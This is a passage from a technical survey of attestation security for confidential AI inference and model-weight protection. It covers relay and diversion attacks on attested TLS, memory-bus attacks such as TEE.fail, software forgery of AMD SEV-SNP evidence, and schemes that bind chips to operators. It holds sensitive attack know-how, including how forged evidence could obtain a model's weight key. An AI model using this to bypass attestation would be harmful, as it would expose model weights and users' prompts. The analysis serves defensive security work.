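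A relay attack on a user exposes that user's prompts, while one on a key service could expose the whole model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's key-release procedure limits the risk to the model, because the attacker would receive an encrypted key that only the genuine loader can decrypt.

### The cuckoo attack

Bryan Parno described the problem for TPMs in the 2008 paper "Bootstrapping Trust in a 'Trusted' Platform" and called it the cuckoo attack. Malware on a user's computer forwards every request for the TPM to the attacker's computer, which has its own genuine TPM. The user's checks succeed but describe the attacker's computer, because the manufacturer's certificate proves that a TPM is genuine but doesn't prove which computer it is in.

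Parno considered putting a fingerprint of the TPM's key on the outside of the case for the user to compare, but this doesn't help if the user never sees the server. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses the processor instead. Two Intel SGX enclaves signed with the same key can derive a shared secret only if they run on the same machine, so one can reject evidence that came from elsewhere. A distant client shares no such secret with the server and has to rely on the connection itself.

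Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018) warned of relay attacks in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, which describes their design for RA-TLS, an early protocol for connecting to an Intel enclave. RA-TLS is a form of attested TLS, which extends the web's standard encrypted channel so that one end also proves what hardware and software it runs on.

### Before, during or after the handshake

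In TLS 1.3, the current version, the key exchange is part of an opening handshake, which works roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a message called ClientHello, which contains a random number and a key share gˣ. The exponent x is the client's secret.
2. The server replies with its own key share, gʸ. Both ends can now compute the shared secret gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot, and derive keys for the rest of the handshake.
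3. The server sends its certificate, signs the messages so far with the matching private key, and sends a closing message called Finished.
4. Both ends derive the application keys, which will encrypt the actual data, from gˣʸ and all the messages up to the server's Finished. The client sends its own Finished and then its data.

The server can supply its evidence at three different times.

| Timing | How it works | Known attacks |
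|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | the server obtains evidence about its public key in advance and puts it in the certificate, as in RA-TLS | replay, diversion |
| During the handshake | the client sends a random number, and the server returns fresh evidence with its certificate | diversion, relay |
| After the handshake | the two ends finish an ordinary handshake and exchange evidence over the encrypted channel | none published |

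The last column follows Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, and Sardar's guidelines.

A companion paper, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), sets out a list of security goals, tests protocols against them and reports diversion attacks on two of them, RA-TLS and an IETF draft that puts the evidence in the handshake. It attributes the attacks to ambiguity about what "identity" means. An ordinary web certificate identifies a provider, whereas evidence identifies a kind of chip and a program. A client that checks only the evidence will therefore accept any genuine chip running the right program, whoever owns it.

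A client can guard against diversion by also requiring the provider's ordinary certificate, so an attacker would have to steal the provider's private key as well. It can also accept only chips that belong to the provider. Certificates of ownership help with this but don't fully solve it. The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a third-party log that lists authorised hosts and their chips' certificates.

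### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

In a paper accepted at ESORICS 2026, a European security conference, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet examined seven sets of values that a server could include in its evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists who uses each set.

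| Values in the evidence | Used by |
|---|---|
| client's TLS random number | Meta, according to slides from July 2026 |
| separate random number for attestation | – |
| early exporter | – |
| server's public key | – |
| attestation number and early exporter | – |
| attestation number and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
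| attestation number, server's public key and early exporter | version 06 of the IETF draft |

The early exporter is a value that both ends compute from the ClientHello. In the handshakes the researchers modelled, the computation involves no secret, so anyone who sees the ClientHello can repeat it. An attacker can also see the random numbers and the public key. None of the seven sets contains a secret shared only by the two ends of one connection.

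The researchers measured the strength of a binding by which key it fixes:

| Level | Key | What the key depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shared secret gˣʸ | the two key shares |
| 2 | client's handshake key | ClientHello and ServerHello |
| 3 | client's application key | everything up to the server's Finished |

For each level, the requirement is

for all e, k and k′: Client(e, k) ∧ Server(e, k′) → k = k′.

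If a client accepts evidence e on a connection with key k, and a server issued e on a connection with key k′, then k and k′ must be equal. In a relay they differ because the client shares k with the attacker. Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1.

None of the seven sets reaches level 3, the only level that covers the application key, which protects prompts. According to Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, the company's response to the analysis, none of the products examined reached level 1. The researchers designed a stronger version that reaches level 2, but they conclude that evidence sent during the handshake cannot reach level 3, because the server must request the evidence before it can know the application key. That key depends on every message up to the server's Finished, including the one that carries the evidence.

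For secrecy, moving from no binding to level 1 probably matters more than moving from level 2 to level 3. If the evidence fixes gˣʸ and the key exchange is sound, an attacker in the middle doesn't know gˣʸ and so cannot derive the application key from it.

### The stolen channel key

When the evidence covers only a random number, the attacker just has to forward the number. When it also covers the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key to sign its own handshake. The public vulnerability record *CVE-2026-33697* describes this harder case in Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware, and rates it 7.5 out of 10. Someone who extracts the private key can relay or divert the session, because the evidence covers the public key but not the channel.

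Accounts differ on how hard it is to get the key. *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in the security firm OffSeq's database, says an attacker needs physical access or an advanced attack on the processor. Sardar and colleagues describe easier routes. A bug in the server's software could leak the key, or an operator could supply it from outside and keep a copy. The key may also be predictable if the machine's random numbers are poor. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for instance, could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, though nobody has shown that this exposed an attested TLS key.

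An attacker who can read a key from protected memory may also be able to read the prompts there, in which case a relay gives the attacker little more. A relay is more useful when the attacker can obtain the key once and keep using it from elsewhere. Gu and colleagues compare designs by the secret an attacker would have to copy.

| Design | Secret to copy | How long the copy is useful |
|---|---|---|
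| RA-TLS | server's signing key | until the operator renews it |
| Alibaba's Confidential MaaS | server's key-agreement key | until the operator renews it |
| Apple's PCC | node's decryption key | until the operator renews it |
| TLS+RA and TLSLatch, discussed below | server's secret exponent y | one connection |

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that, in the audited version of Meta's system, an attacker who had compromised a single session could have reused its evidence indefinitely and run a fake server anywhere in the world. In response, Meta included the client's TLS random number in every attestation report. Meta now also creates a new key pair for each connection request. An attacker would have to steal each key during the handshake in which the server uses it, so Meta is much less exposed than a service with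 a long-lived key, although the formal analysis puts both in the same class.

The score of 7.5 also needs careful interpretation. Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, has the same score but required no stolen key. Sardar and colleagues also compare the score with those of attacks on confidential chips, which range from 2.5 to 5.9, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Two of the chip attacks they list, TEE.fail and WireTap, have no score and require the kind of physical access that chip makers exclude from their promises. An attacker might well need to use one of these chip attacks first to steal the channel key.

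### How vendors responded

The researchers told the first vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the limitations in February 2026, set out a plan to address them, and published an advisory in March. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype in July. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast the same month.

Privasys, which sells software for confidential virtual machines, published advisories in September and within a day changed two of its components to provide evidence after the handshake. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) records an October fix for a third component, whose evidence had covered the public key and the client's random number but nothing specific to the TLS session. Privasys had rated the flaw's severity at 7.4 in September, while the October record gives 9.1 on a newer version of the scale.

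As of September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. Meta's October document describes evidence that covers the client's random number and the server's public key, but no shared secret.

Sardar and colleagues count fourteen published advisories against designs that present attestation evidence during the handshake. These cover fewer than fourteen distinct problems. Three describe the original Cocos AI flaw, including a European database entry that duplicates the CVE, and five report the same missing link in different Privasys components. The most severe advisory, for Contrast, is titled as a failure of policies to detect substituted software images, which sounds like a fault in checking software rather than in the handshake. The vendors' acknowledgements are better evidence of a real flaw than the number of advisories, since the vendors had no interest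 in confirming a flaw that didn't exist.

### The dispute at the IETF

An IETF working group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) is meant to standardise attested TLS. The original handshake design was withdrawn by its drafters in July 2026. Sheffer, Mihalcea and others have continued with a successor that changes the values in the evidence and adds another round of attestation after the handshake. A competing draft relies only on evidence provided after the handshake.

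The case for evidence during the handshake is mostly practical:

- The client knows what it is talking to before it sends any data. With later evidence, the channel is already open, and every application has to hold its data back until the check succeeds. A programmer who forgets this exposes the prompts, although everything appears to work.
- Existing application protocols need no changes, because they start only after the handshake. Later evidence requires extra messages inside the application's own protocol or some new layer below it.
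- The evidence travels with messages that the two ends exchange anyway, which saves a round trip.
- The relay attack on a design that covers the server's key assumes that somebody has taken a private key out of the TEE, which is what the TEE is supposed to prevent.

Sardar and colleagues reply that most uses need repeated attestation, so the software has to support evidence after the handshake anyway. A client that needs only one check can make it immediately after connecting. They ask what the combined design offers that later evidence alone does not, and how any evidence can be specific to a channel without involving a shared secret. They also argue that an attacker can exploit the time spent creating and checking signatures during the handshake.

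These replies deal well with relays but don't answer the objection about forgetful programmers. A standard could answer it by requiring TLS software to block application data until the evidence arrives. The two camps also agree on more than their argument suggests. Sheffer, Mihalcea and Sardar co-wrote a 2025 paper on TLS+RA, a design that ties evidence to the current handshake through the shared secret. Both current proposals send evidence after the handshake, and the open question is whether to send some earlier as well. By mid-September 2026, the successor draft had reached version 06, and its critics were still urging developers to abandon the approach.

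### Evidence after the handshake

After the handshake, both ends can compute a value called exported keying material from the handshake's secrets and messages. The client sends a new random number over the encrypted channel, and the server returns evidence that covers both the number and the exported value. A relay has two connections, one between the client and the attacker and one between the attacker and the genuine server. Their exported values differ, so the genuine server's evidence doesn't match what the client computed, even if the attacker has stolen a signing key.

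The server's approved software must compute the exported value itself. If an attacker could choose what the hardware signs, it could supply the value from its own connection with the client.

The client can repeat the exchange during a long connection. The initial exchange delays the first prompt by at least one extra round trip to the server, which might take about 100 milliseconds. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on this method, but a formal proof of its security was still in progress.

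### TLSLatch

TLSLatch, published in September 2026, is the system that Gu and colleagues built to avoid a second layer of encryption. It is meant for services whose developers don't want to change their applications or TLS software. One program runs inside the server's confidential virtual machine and another on the client:

1. The client starts an ordinary handshake, and its TLSLatch program lets the ClientHello through.
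2. The server replies with its key share Y = gʸ. The program on the server confirms that a TLS connection on that machine sent it.
3. The server's hardware signs evidence that covers H(server role ‖ group ‖ Y), where "group" is the type of key exchange.
4. The client's program computes the same hash from the share it received and checks the evidence. Until then it holds back everything else the client tries to send.
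5. If the check succeeds, the program releases the waiting packets and takes no further part in the connection. If not, it blocks them.

An attacker who substitutes another key share has no evidence for it, and one who passes on the genuine share doesn't know y, so they cannot derive the keys even with the server's stolen certificate key. The client's program enforces the wait, so an application cannot accidentally send a prompt too early.

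TLSLatch's evidence covers a public key share but not the shared secret, which Sardar and colleagues think it must cover. TLSLatch therefore depends on the server's operating system and TLS software to keep the matching private key, y, inside the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues prove that a stolen certificate key is not enough to read a request, assuming that this software works correctly and that nobody can forge evidence. The proof covers only full handshakes, not resumed sessions or data that a client sends before the handshake finishes. An attacker who has the provider's certificate key and also controls a machine that the client's policy accepts can still read requests.

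They tested TLSLatch on a server with confidential-computing hardware from Hygon, a Chinese chip maker.

| Client | 1 KB request with TLSLatch | Extra time for a 64 MB request, compared with ordinary TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 6.09 ms | 4.6% |
| Windows | 13.04 ms | 1.7% |
| macOS | 10.53 ms | 0.4% |

For the small requests, TLSLatch added between 2.9 and 5.8 milliseconds to ordinary TLS. The extra time stayed near 4 milliseconds even with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, because the attestation runs alongside the handshake. TLS+RA, which requires modified TLS software, took 6.10 milliseconds on Linux, almost the same as TLSLatch. TLSLatch took 8.88 milliseconds when both ends attested to each other.

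The limit is the number of new connections. The hardware needs about 3.37 milliseconds to produce a report, which allows at most

1,000 / 3.37 ≈ 297 reports per second.

With 64 concurrent requests, TLSLatch handled 271 connections per second and TLS+RA handled 291. *OpenPcc* avoids this limit by giving many users the same stored result, but evidence for a single connection can't be reused for other users.

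In TLSLatch's batch mode, each report covers 11 to 18 connections on average. This mode handled 2,894 requests per second, 94 per cent of the rate of ordinary TLS. However, the client sends its data without waiting for confirmation, which took more than four seconds on average for the oldest connection in a batch. By then an attacker could have read the prompt. A chat service can instead keep connections open and send many prompts over each one. A key service for model weights makes so few connections that it can use a separate report for every key release.

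## Evidence forged with stolen keys

Tying evidence to a connection does not help if the evidence is false. A thief who has extracted an attestation key can sign any measurements, on any computer, and the signature and certificates will still be valid.

Suppose a thief takes the attestation key from one TDX server and uses it to sign evidence for an ordinary computer that records every prompt it receives. A verifier following Voit and colleagues' grading draft could then report:

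| Claim | The computer's real state | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| hardware | no memory protection in use | 2, genuine |
| instance-identity | uses another machine's key | 2, if the verifier recognises every chip Intel has certified |
| executables | runs a program that records prompts | 3, only approved programs during startup |
| runtime-opaque | its administrator can read all its memory | 2, hidden from the operator |

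The thief gets the last grade without further effort, because the draft lets a relying party infer it from the type of chip that signed the evidence. With these grades, the computer passes even the strict policy for weights, so a key service would give it the key to a model and users' devices would encrypt prompts for it.

Forged evidence can also draw traffic towards a bad router. In the earlier network example, router B is on the fastest route, but the hard rule keeps sensitive traffic off it because its firmware has a known flaw. An attacker who obtains the attestation key from B's TPM can sign the register values that the repaired firmware would produce. B's hardware grade then rises to affirming, the route through B becomes the fastest one that qualifies, and all the sensitive traffic moves to it.

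In a network that admits any server with valid evidence, a thief can also use one stolen key to sign for any number of fake servers. If 100 fake servers join 900 genuine ones and a load balancer picks at random, the thief receives a tenth of all requests. A careful operator could notice that the fake servers all present the same chip's certificate.

### TEE.fail

For years, the main argument against worrying about such thefts was their cost. A 2020 study put the equipment for observing traffic between a server's processor and memory at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues observed this traffic with second-hand equipment for less than $1,000. They announced the attack in October 2025 and summarised it in a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which the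 machine's owner has.

On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the processor's certification key, which is used to certify attestation keys. They could then certify their own attestation keys and use them to sign anything. The machines had the status "UpToDate", Intel's rating for a platform with all current security fixes, so the forgeries would have passed a policy that required the latest updates.

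*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged quote that verified as UpToDate even though its measurements were nonsensical. A verifier that also compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected the quote, but a real thief would copy the approved values, which are often public.

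The researchers defeated NVIDIA's attestation without breaking its chips, by presenting genuine GPU evidence from a different computer as their own. Only attested software in the virtual machine ties a GPU to its server, and a forged processor quote can make it appear that this software is running. They ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's check.

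Better protection for attestation keys would not have been enough. On a server of the Secret blockchain network, the researchers extracted the application's own private key rather than the attestation key, which gave them a master key shared across the network. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the memory from someone physically tapping the hardware.

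These demonstrations recovered short keys, not gigabytes of arbitrary data. Model weights are still at risk, because a thief with forged evidence can get the 32-byte data key from the key service and decrypt the weights elsewhere.

### Encryption that repeats itself

TEE.fail works because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The encrypted value depends on only three things:

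ciphertext = E(key, address, data).

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the memory receives the same ciphertext twice. An observer can't decrypt it but can see that the value has repeated. Suppose a program processes a thousand applications and writes either "approve" or "refuse" to the same address for each one. An observer who learns one decision can work out all the others. Cryptographic software can leak its secret key in a similar way when the key determines which of a few known values the software writes to memory.

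Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers avoided this by adding an input that changed with every write:

ciphertext = E(key, address, changing value, data).

Intel's older design encrypted the same data differently each time. Chuang and colleagues call the later design a step back, which Intel took to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Large AI models need the extra memory, so an AI company can't simply return to the older design.

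Intel has indicated that a microcode update, which revises a processor's internal instructions, cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware is in use. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Two other teams had published related attacks a few weeks before TEE.fail. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* reports that the teams, one in the United States and one in Europe, worked independently and published their papers within days of each other.

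| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, used by newer servers |
| What the attacker does | observes encrypted memory | redirects memory accesses, then reads and writes protected data | observes encrypted memory |
| Weakness | repeated ciphertext | no protection against redirection | repeated ciphertext |

The WireTap researchers joined Secret's test network with forged evidence and received the seed from which its servers derive their keys. A fake inference server would get the key to a model's weights in much the same way. The researchers concluded that such networks should not admit arbitrary machines as trusted members.

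For Battering RAM, Intel points to an integrity mode on its newer processors that gives additional protection against redirected memory. This mode wouldn't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because an attacker who only reads memory traffic changes nothing that an integrity check could detect.

### Forgery by software alone

AMD's attestation keys stay in a separate secure processor and out of main memory, so TEE.fail did not extract them. But in 2026, researchers published several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that require no physical access.

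AMD had designed its keys to survive some bugs. Each chip has a secret root seed, and each firmware version receives a value derived from it. In simplified form, the values make a chain:

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ).

Here v is the firmware's security version, from 0 to 255, and H is a hash function. Version 6 firmware can compute the value for version 5, but not the reverse. If a flaw in version 5 leaks its value, a thief can forge evidence for version 5 and earlier, but cannot fool a verifier that requires version 6.

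*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacked the way a server initialises its protection. A malicious hypervisor and motherboard firmware could prevent the secure processor from setting up the table that keeps other software out of a confidential virtual machine. The attacker could then read and change the virtual machine's memory, switch on its debug mode and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats both the hypervisor and this firmware as untrusted, so its protection was meant to withstand such an attack.

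AMD's bulletin on this flaw, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), gives minimum version numbers that a verifier can require. AMD released the fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025 and published the bulletin in April 2026. A model owner could therefore exclude vulnerable machines, provided the cloud provider had installed the update. AMD rated the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and counted only damage to integrity. That rating seems too low for weights and prompts, since the researchers report that they could also read arbitrary memory.

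*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a second attack on the same internal interconnect. The attack forged attestation reports and switched on debug mode in every attempt on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. The attacker needed control of the hypervisor but no prior knowledge of the victim's virtual machine. AMD accepted the flaw as within scope. *StackWarp* (2026) reports another software attack, which breaks the integrity of SEV-SNP machines through a different part of the processor.

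The theft of a root seed is more serious because no version requirement can exclude the thief. From the root seed, s₂₅₅, a thief can compute the value for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released, and can therefore always forge evidence that the chip runs fully updated firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract this seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They began with a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details.

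A strict policy for weights should therefore reject all Milan processors, or accept only individual chips the owner has reason to trust. The experiments do not show that later generations have the same weakness.

### What "out of scope" leaves out

The chip makers did not dispute that the physical attacks work. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research extends to three recent families of the company's server processors, but repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Intel had earlier declined to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap and Battering RAM, citing a 2021 publication that set out this limit. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope.

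AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD also calls this attack out of scope, but fixed it as an extra precaution. It may have treated this attack differently because a company can update the firmware in existing servers but can't replace their memory encryption.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Customers had some reason to expect this protection. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a republished Ars Technica article, quotes Anthropic as saying that an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". Meta repeated an industry group's claim of protection against anyone with physical access. Anthropic's wording is accurate for someone who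 steals memory chips, but not for someone who eavesdrops on the server while it is running.

How much the exclusion matters depends on who can open the server. In the model owner's own data centre, the exclusion is mostly reasonable for weights, because the owner can guard the building and already has a copy of the model. It is less reasonable for prompts, because a user who relies on attestation wants protection from the AI company, whose staff can open the servers.

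The exclusion is easier to accept in a large cloud. The Ritual engineer's survey describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would need equipment, entry, time with a running server and probably help from several people. But the attack takes only about 15 minutes according to the survey, and three according to the press report that Schneier quotes. A technician replacing faulty memory has a legitimate reason to spend that long with an open server.

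On a customer's or foreign operator's premises, the operator is also the most likely thief, so the exclusion removes most of the benefit the model owner hoped for. Attestation can still stop a remote intruder or a junior administrator there.

An owner who uses only guarded data centres is still at risk if its key service accepts every genuine chip, because a thief can buy a server of an accepted type and extract that server's key at home. The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks therefore makes sense only if the relying party checks which machine it is dealing with.

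This check is often impossible with ordinary evidence. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines so that outsiders can inspect it. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone can run this firmware on their own TDX server and produce evidence that looks exactly like Google's, without stealing a key. At the time of the survey, Google did not sign anything to show that an ordinary TDX virtual machine was in one of its data centres.

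### Proving who holds the machine

Intel advises relying parties to find out how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. One approach is for an organisation to sign a statement that it controls a particular chip. A verifier checks the attestation evidence as usual and then looks for a valid statement about the same chip. Under the grading draft, it can then give a genuine but unlisted chip a 97 for "instance-identity" instead of a 2.

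AMD offers provider-specific keys, which can sign evidence in place of a chip's own key. AMD derives them for registered cloud providers, and the certificate shows which provider's machine produced the evidence. A server in someone's garage should be unable to obtain one. According to Sakurai, AMD's documentation does not appear to open these keys to other organisations, so a model owner with its own data centre couldn't use them. Shen and Qin note that AMD uses the chip's own key to securely deliver the provider's key, so their attack also undermines the protection of provider-specific keys on Milan processors.

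In Intel's version, the platform's owner or someone acting for it signs a statement that links the platform's identifier to the owner's name. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines this statement. The verifier accepts the link if the same identifier appears in the evidence. Intel has released tools that create and check these statements. If a server changes owners, a factory reset gives it a new identifier, so the old statement no longer matches.

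According to the draft, an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Relying parties have to decide which signers to accept. The signer may not be the machine's owner, so a model owner who wants a cloud provider itself to vouch for its machines has to check the names of both the signer and the machine's owner.

Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which adds evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. They prototyped it on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. The TPM and the confidential virtual machine both record how the virtual machine started, so the verifier can compare the two sets of measurements. It then works in one of two ways:

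- **The provider manages the host.** The virtual machine uses a virtual TPM that the provider runs in software. The verifier has to trust the provider to operate it honestly.
- **The customer rents the whole server.** A physical TPM protects the virtual TPM's key and releases it only if the host started the approved software. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of that key in its own evidence, which ties the two together even if the host's administrator is hostile.

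This is meant to stop an attacker who runs the virtual machine at home and borrows TPM evidence from a genuine cloud server. But the security proof assumes that nobody can forge hardware signatures. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could write any measurements into the Intel half of the evidence, including ones copied from a rented cloud server. The protection would then depend on how hard it is to relay the TPM half, which the proof does not establish for this case.

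The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which shares a name with that paper but is a separate project, maintains a register of chips and their locations. Several organisations run it jointly, and a majority must approve additions. Members can visit a data centre to confirm that a chip is there. These visits make the register less dependent on the operator's word, but they are expensive. The Ritual engineer found that only human witnessing was in operation and that outsiders could not yet query the register.

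TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, is simpler. Every major TEE chip has an identifier, and an organisation issues an ordinary digital certificate for each identifier in its fleet. The verifier compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from a server outside the fleet does not help an attacker, because the chip maker's certificate links the key to that server. The verifier must check this link, since a thief can write a false identifier into a forged report but not into the chip maker's certificate.

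| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider-specific keys | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | AMD | available |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | the owner or its delegate | Intel | draft standard, with tools |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | the cloud provider, through a TPM | Intel in the prototype | research prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | several organisations jointly | chips with a usable identifier | early operation |
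| TEE Anchor | any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | research prototype |

In Sakurai's tests, TEE Anchor added about 5.2 milliseconds to verification on a TDX server. This increase was as high as 36 per cent only because ordinary verification was so quick. With a remote verifier for Intel SGX, TEE Anchor added 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5 per cent. The Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

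Sakurai compares these figures with those Rezabek and colleagues report for TPM quotes, which are 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one. The comparison somewhat overstates TEE Anchor's advantage, because its figure is the time to check a certificate issued in advance, while a TPM has to sign something new for each quote. That new signature also provides evidence about the host that a stored certificate cannot.

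The difference would matter to a chat service that attests every new connection, because 300 milliseconds is long compared with the few milliseconds that TLSLatch adds. It hardly matters for releasing weights, because a terabyte takes more than 13 minutes to arrive at 10 gigabits per second, so an owner can wait half a second for a TPM. For that purpose, the better argument for TEE Anchor is that an organisation can use it on chips from different makers without depending on a TPM, which may have flaws of its own.

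### Trust returns to the operator

Under these schemes, a thief can no longer get a useful key just by buying a server of the right type, because the key must come from a machine on the accepted list. According to the Ritual engineer, every network vulnerable to WireTap and TEE.fail that published a response either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards.

However, the relying party has to trust some of the operator's staff again, because an endorsement identifies who is responsible for a chip but not what anyone has attached to it. An insider who attacks an endorsed server obtains a key that passes both the chip maker's check and the ownership check. Sakurai explicitly excludes this attacker and leaves the physical security of endorsed machines to the organisation.

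Rezabek and colleagues defend this trust by arguing that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. The argument is persuasive for a company that rents servers to thousands of customers, but it doesn't apply to an employee who takes a competitor's bribe. It also weakens as the potential gain from an attack grows, and the weights of a leading AI model may be worth more to a foreign government than any single customer is to a cloud provider.

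Governments can also pressure the operator. The Ritual engineer notes that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and can forbid the recipient to reveal the demand. A demand for records is different, though, from an order to tamper with a running server. The survey also suggests that a government might obtain chip makers' root keys by legal means, but calls this speculative. Still, an endorsement that names the operator shows a customer which government could make demands of that operator.

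*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends choosing a host that has no incentive to cheat either side. Its example is a developer who wants certificates for proprietary software, but the same rule easily applies to AI services. A neutral cloud provider is a better host for private prompts than the AI company, which might want to read them, and a better host for weights than a customer who might want to copy them.

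An endorsement is least useful when the machine's owner is the suspected thief. Suppose a hospital runs a proprietary model on its own server and signs a statement that the server belongs to it. The statement is true, but it confirms that the server is held by the one party with both a motive to steal the model and unlimited access to the machine. An independent inspector's visit would provide better evidence, but only about the day of the visit. The model's owner could also require tamper-evident equipment or keep its most valuable models off the hospital's premises.

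Model owners can reduce the insider risk by accepting fewer machines. If the key service accepts all of a provider's 100,000 endorsed servers, compromising any one of them is enough to obtain the weights. An owner who rents 50 servers can list only those 50 chips, so an insider has to reach one of them. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware it uses and Meta's log of authorised hosts already allow a similar restriction. The drawback is that the provider can't move the model to a spare machine until the owner approves that machine.

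The list also has to change when someone steals a key. TEE Anchor lets an organisation revoke a chip's certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Intel's draft has no such mechanism for individual endorsements, and its tool makes them valid for five years unless the issuer chooses a shorter period.

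## Evidence that is out of date

Genuine evidence from a machine on the accepted list can still mislead a relying party if it describes the machine as it was an hour or a year ago. Four problems can cause this, and solving one does not solve the others.

| Problem | Example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replays old evidence | a router that now runs malware presents last week's quote | proof of when the device signed |
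| The device changed after the measurement | an attacker takes over a loader an hour after it started | measurement while programs run |
| The verifier uses old reference values | the verifier doesn't yet know of a firmware flaw | prompt updates from the chip maker |
| The verifier accepts a revoked key | a thief signs with a key that the chip maker revoked yesterday | a current revocation check |

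### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to establish when a device produced its evidence.

The random number that a verifier sends to a device is called a nonce. It requires no clock on the device, but it costs an extra round trip, and the verifier has to remember each nonce until the evidence arrives. A nonce proves only that the device signed after the verifier chose the number. The measurements themselves may be much older, since a router that last started in January can sign January's hashes with today's nonce. If the verifier trusts the device to report how long it has held the values, it can add the two intervals:

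time since the verifier sent the nonce + age of the values at signing < limit.

Timestamps avoid the round trip. The device signs the time along with its measurements, and the verifier compares that time with its own clock. Both clocks have to be accurate, and the age limit for evidence has to allow for the difference between them. An attacker who can set a device's clock forward could collect evidence dated next week, compromise the device and present the evidence when that date arrives. RFC 9334 noted in 2023 that many TEEs had no clock of their own. *TriHaRd* (2025) reports that Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP now protect a virtual machine's time counter from the hypervisor. A reliable counter measures elapsed time, but the machine still needs another source for the date.

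With epoch identifiers, a central distributor periodically sends every participant a new identifier, for example once a minute. Devices include the latest identifier in their evidence, and the verifier accepts the current one and perhaps the previous one. Only the distributor needs a clock, and the verifier stores only a few identifiers no matter how many devices it checks, so this method suits a network with thousands of routers.

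Epoch identifiers are easier to attack than nonces. Someone who can forge them can hold the whole network in an old epoch, so the distributor has to authenticate its messages. But authentication doesn't stop a compromised router from withholding new identifiers from the verifier. The verifier then still treats the old epoch as current and may accept evidence that the router produced before the compromise. Birkholz and colleagues say detecting lost or reordered messages does not stop this attack.

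A device can also change immediately after it signs, whichever method it uses. The methods can only limit the evidence's age to what the relying party will accept.

### Programs subverted after start-up

An attacker can take over a running loader without changing the registers, so every later quote can contain the same hashes as before, no matter how often the verifier requests one.

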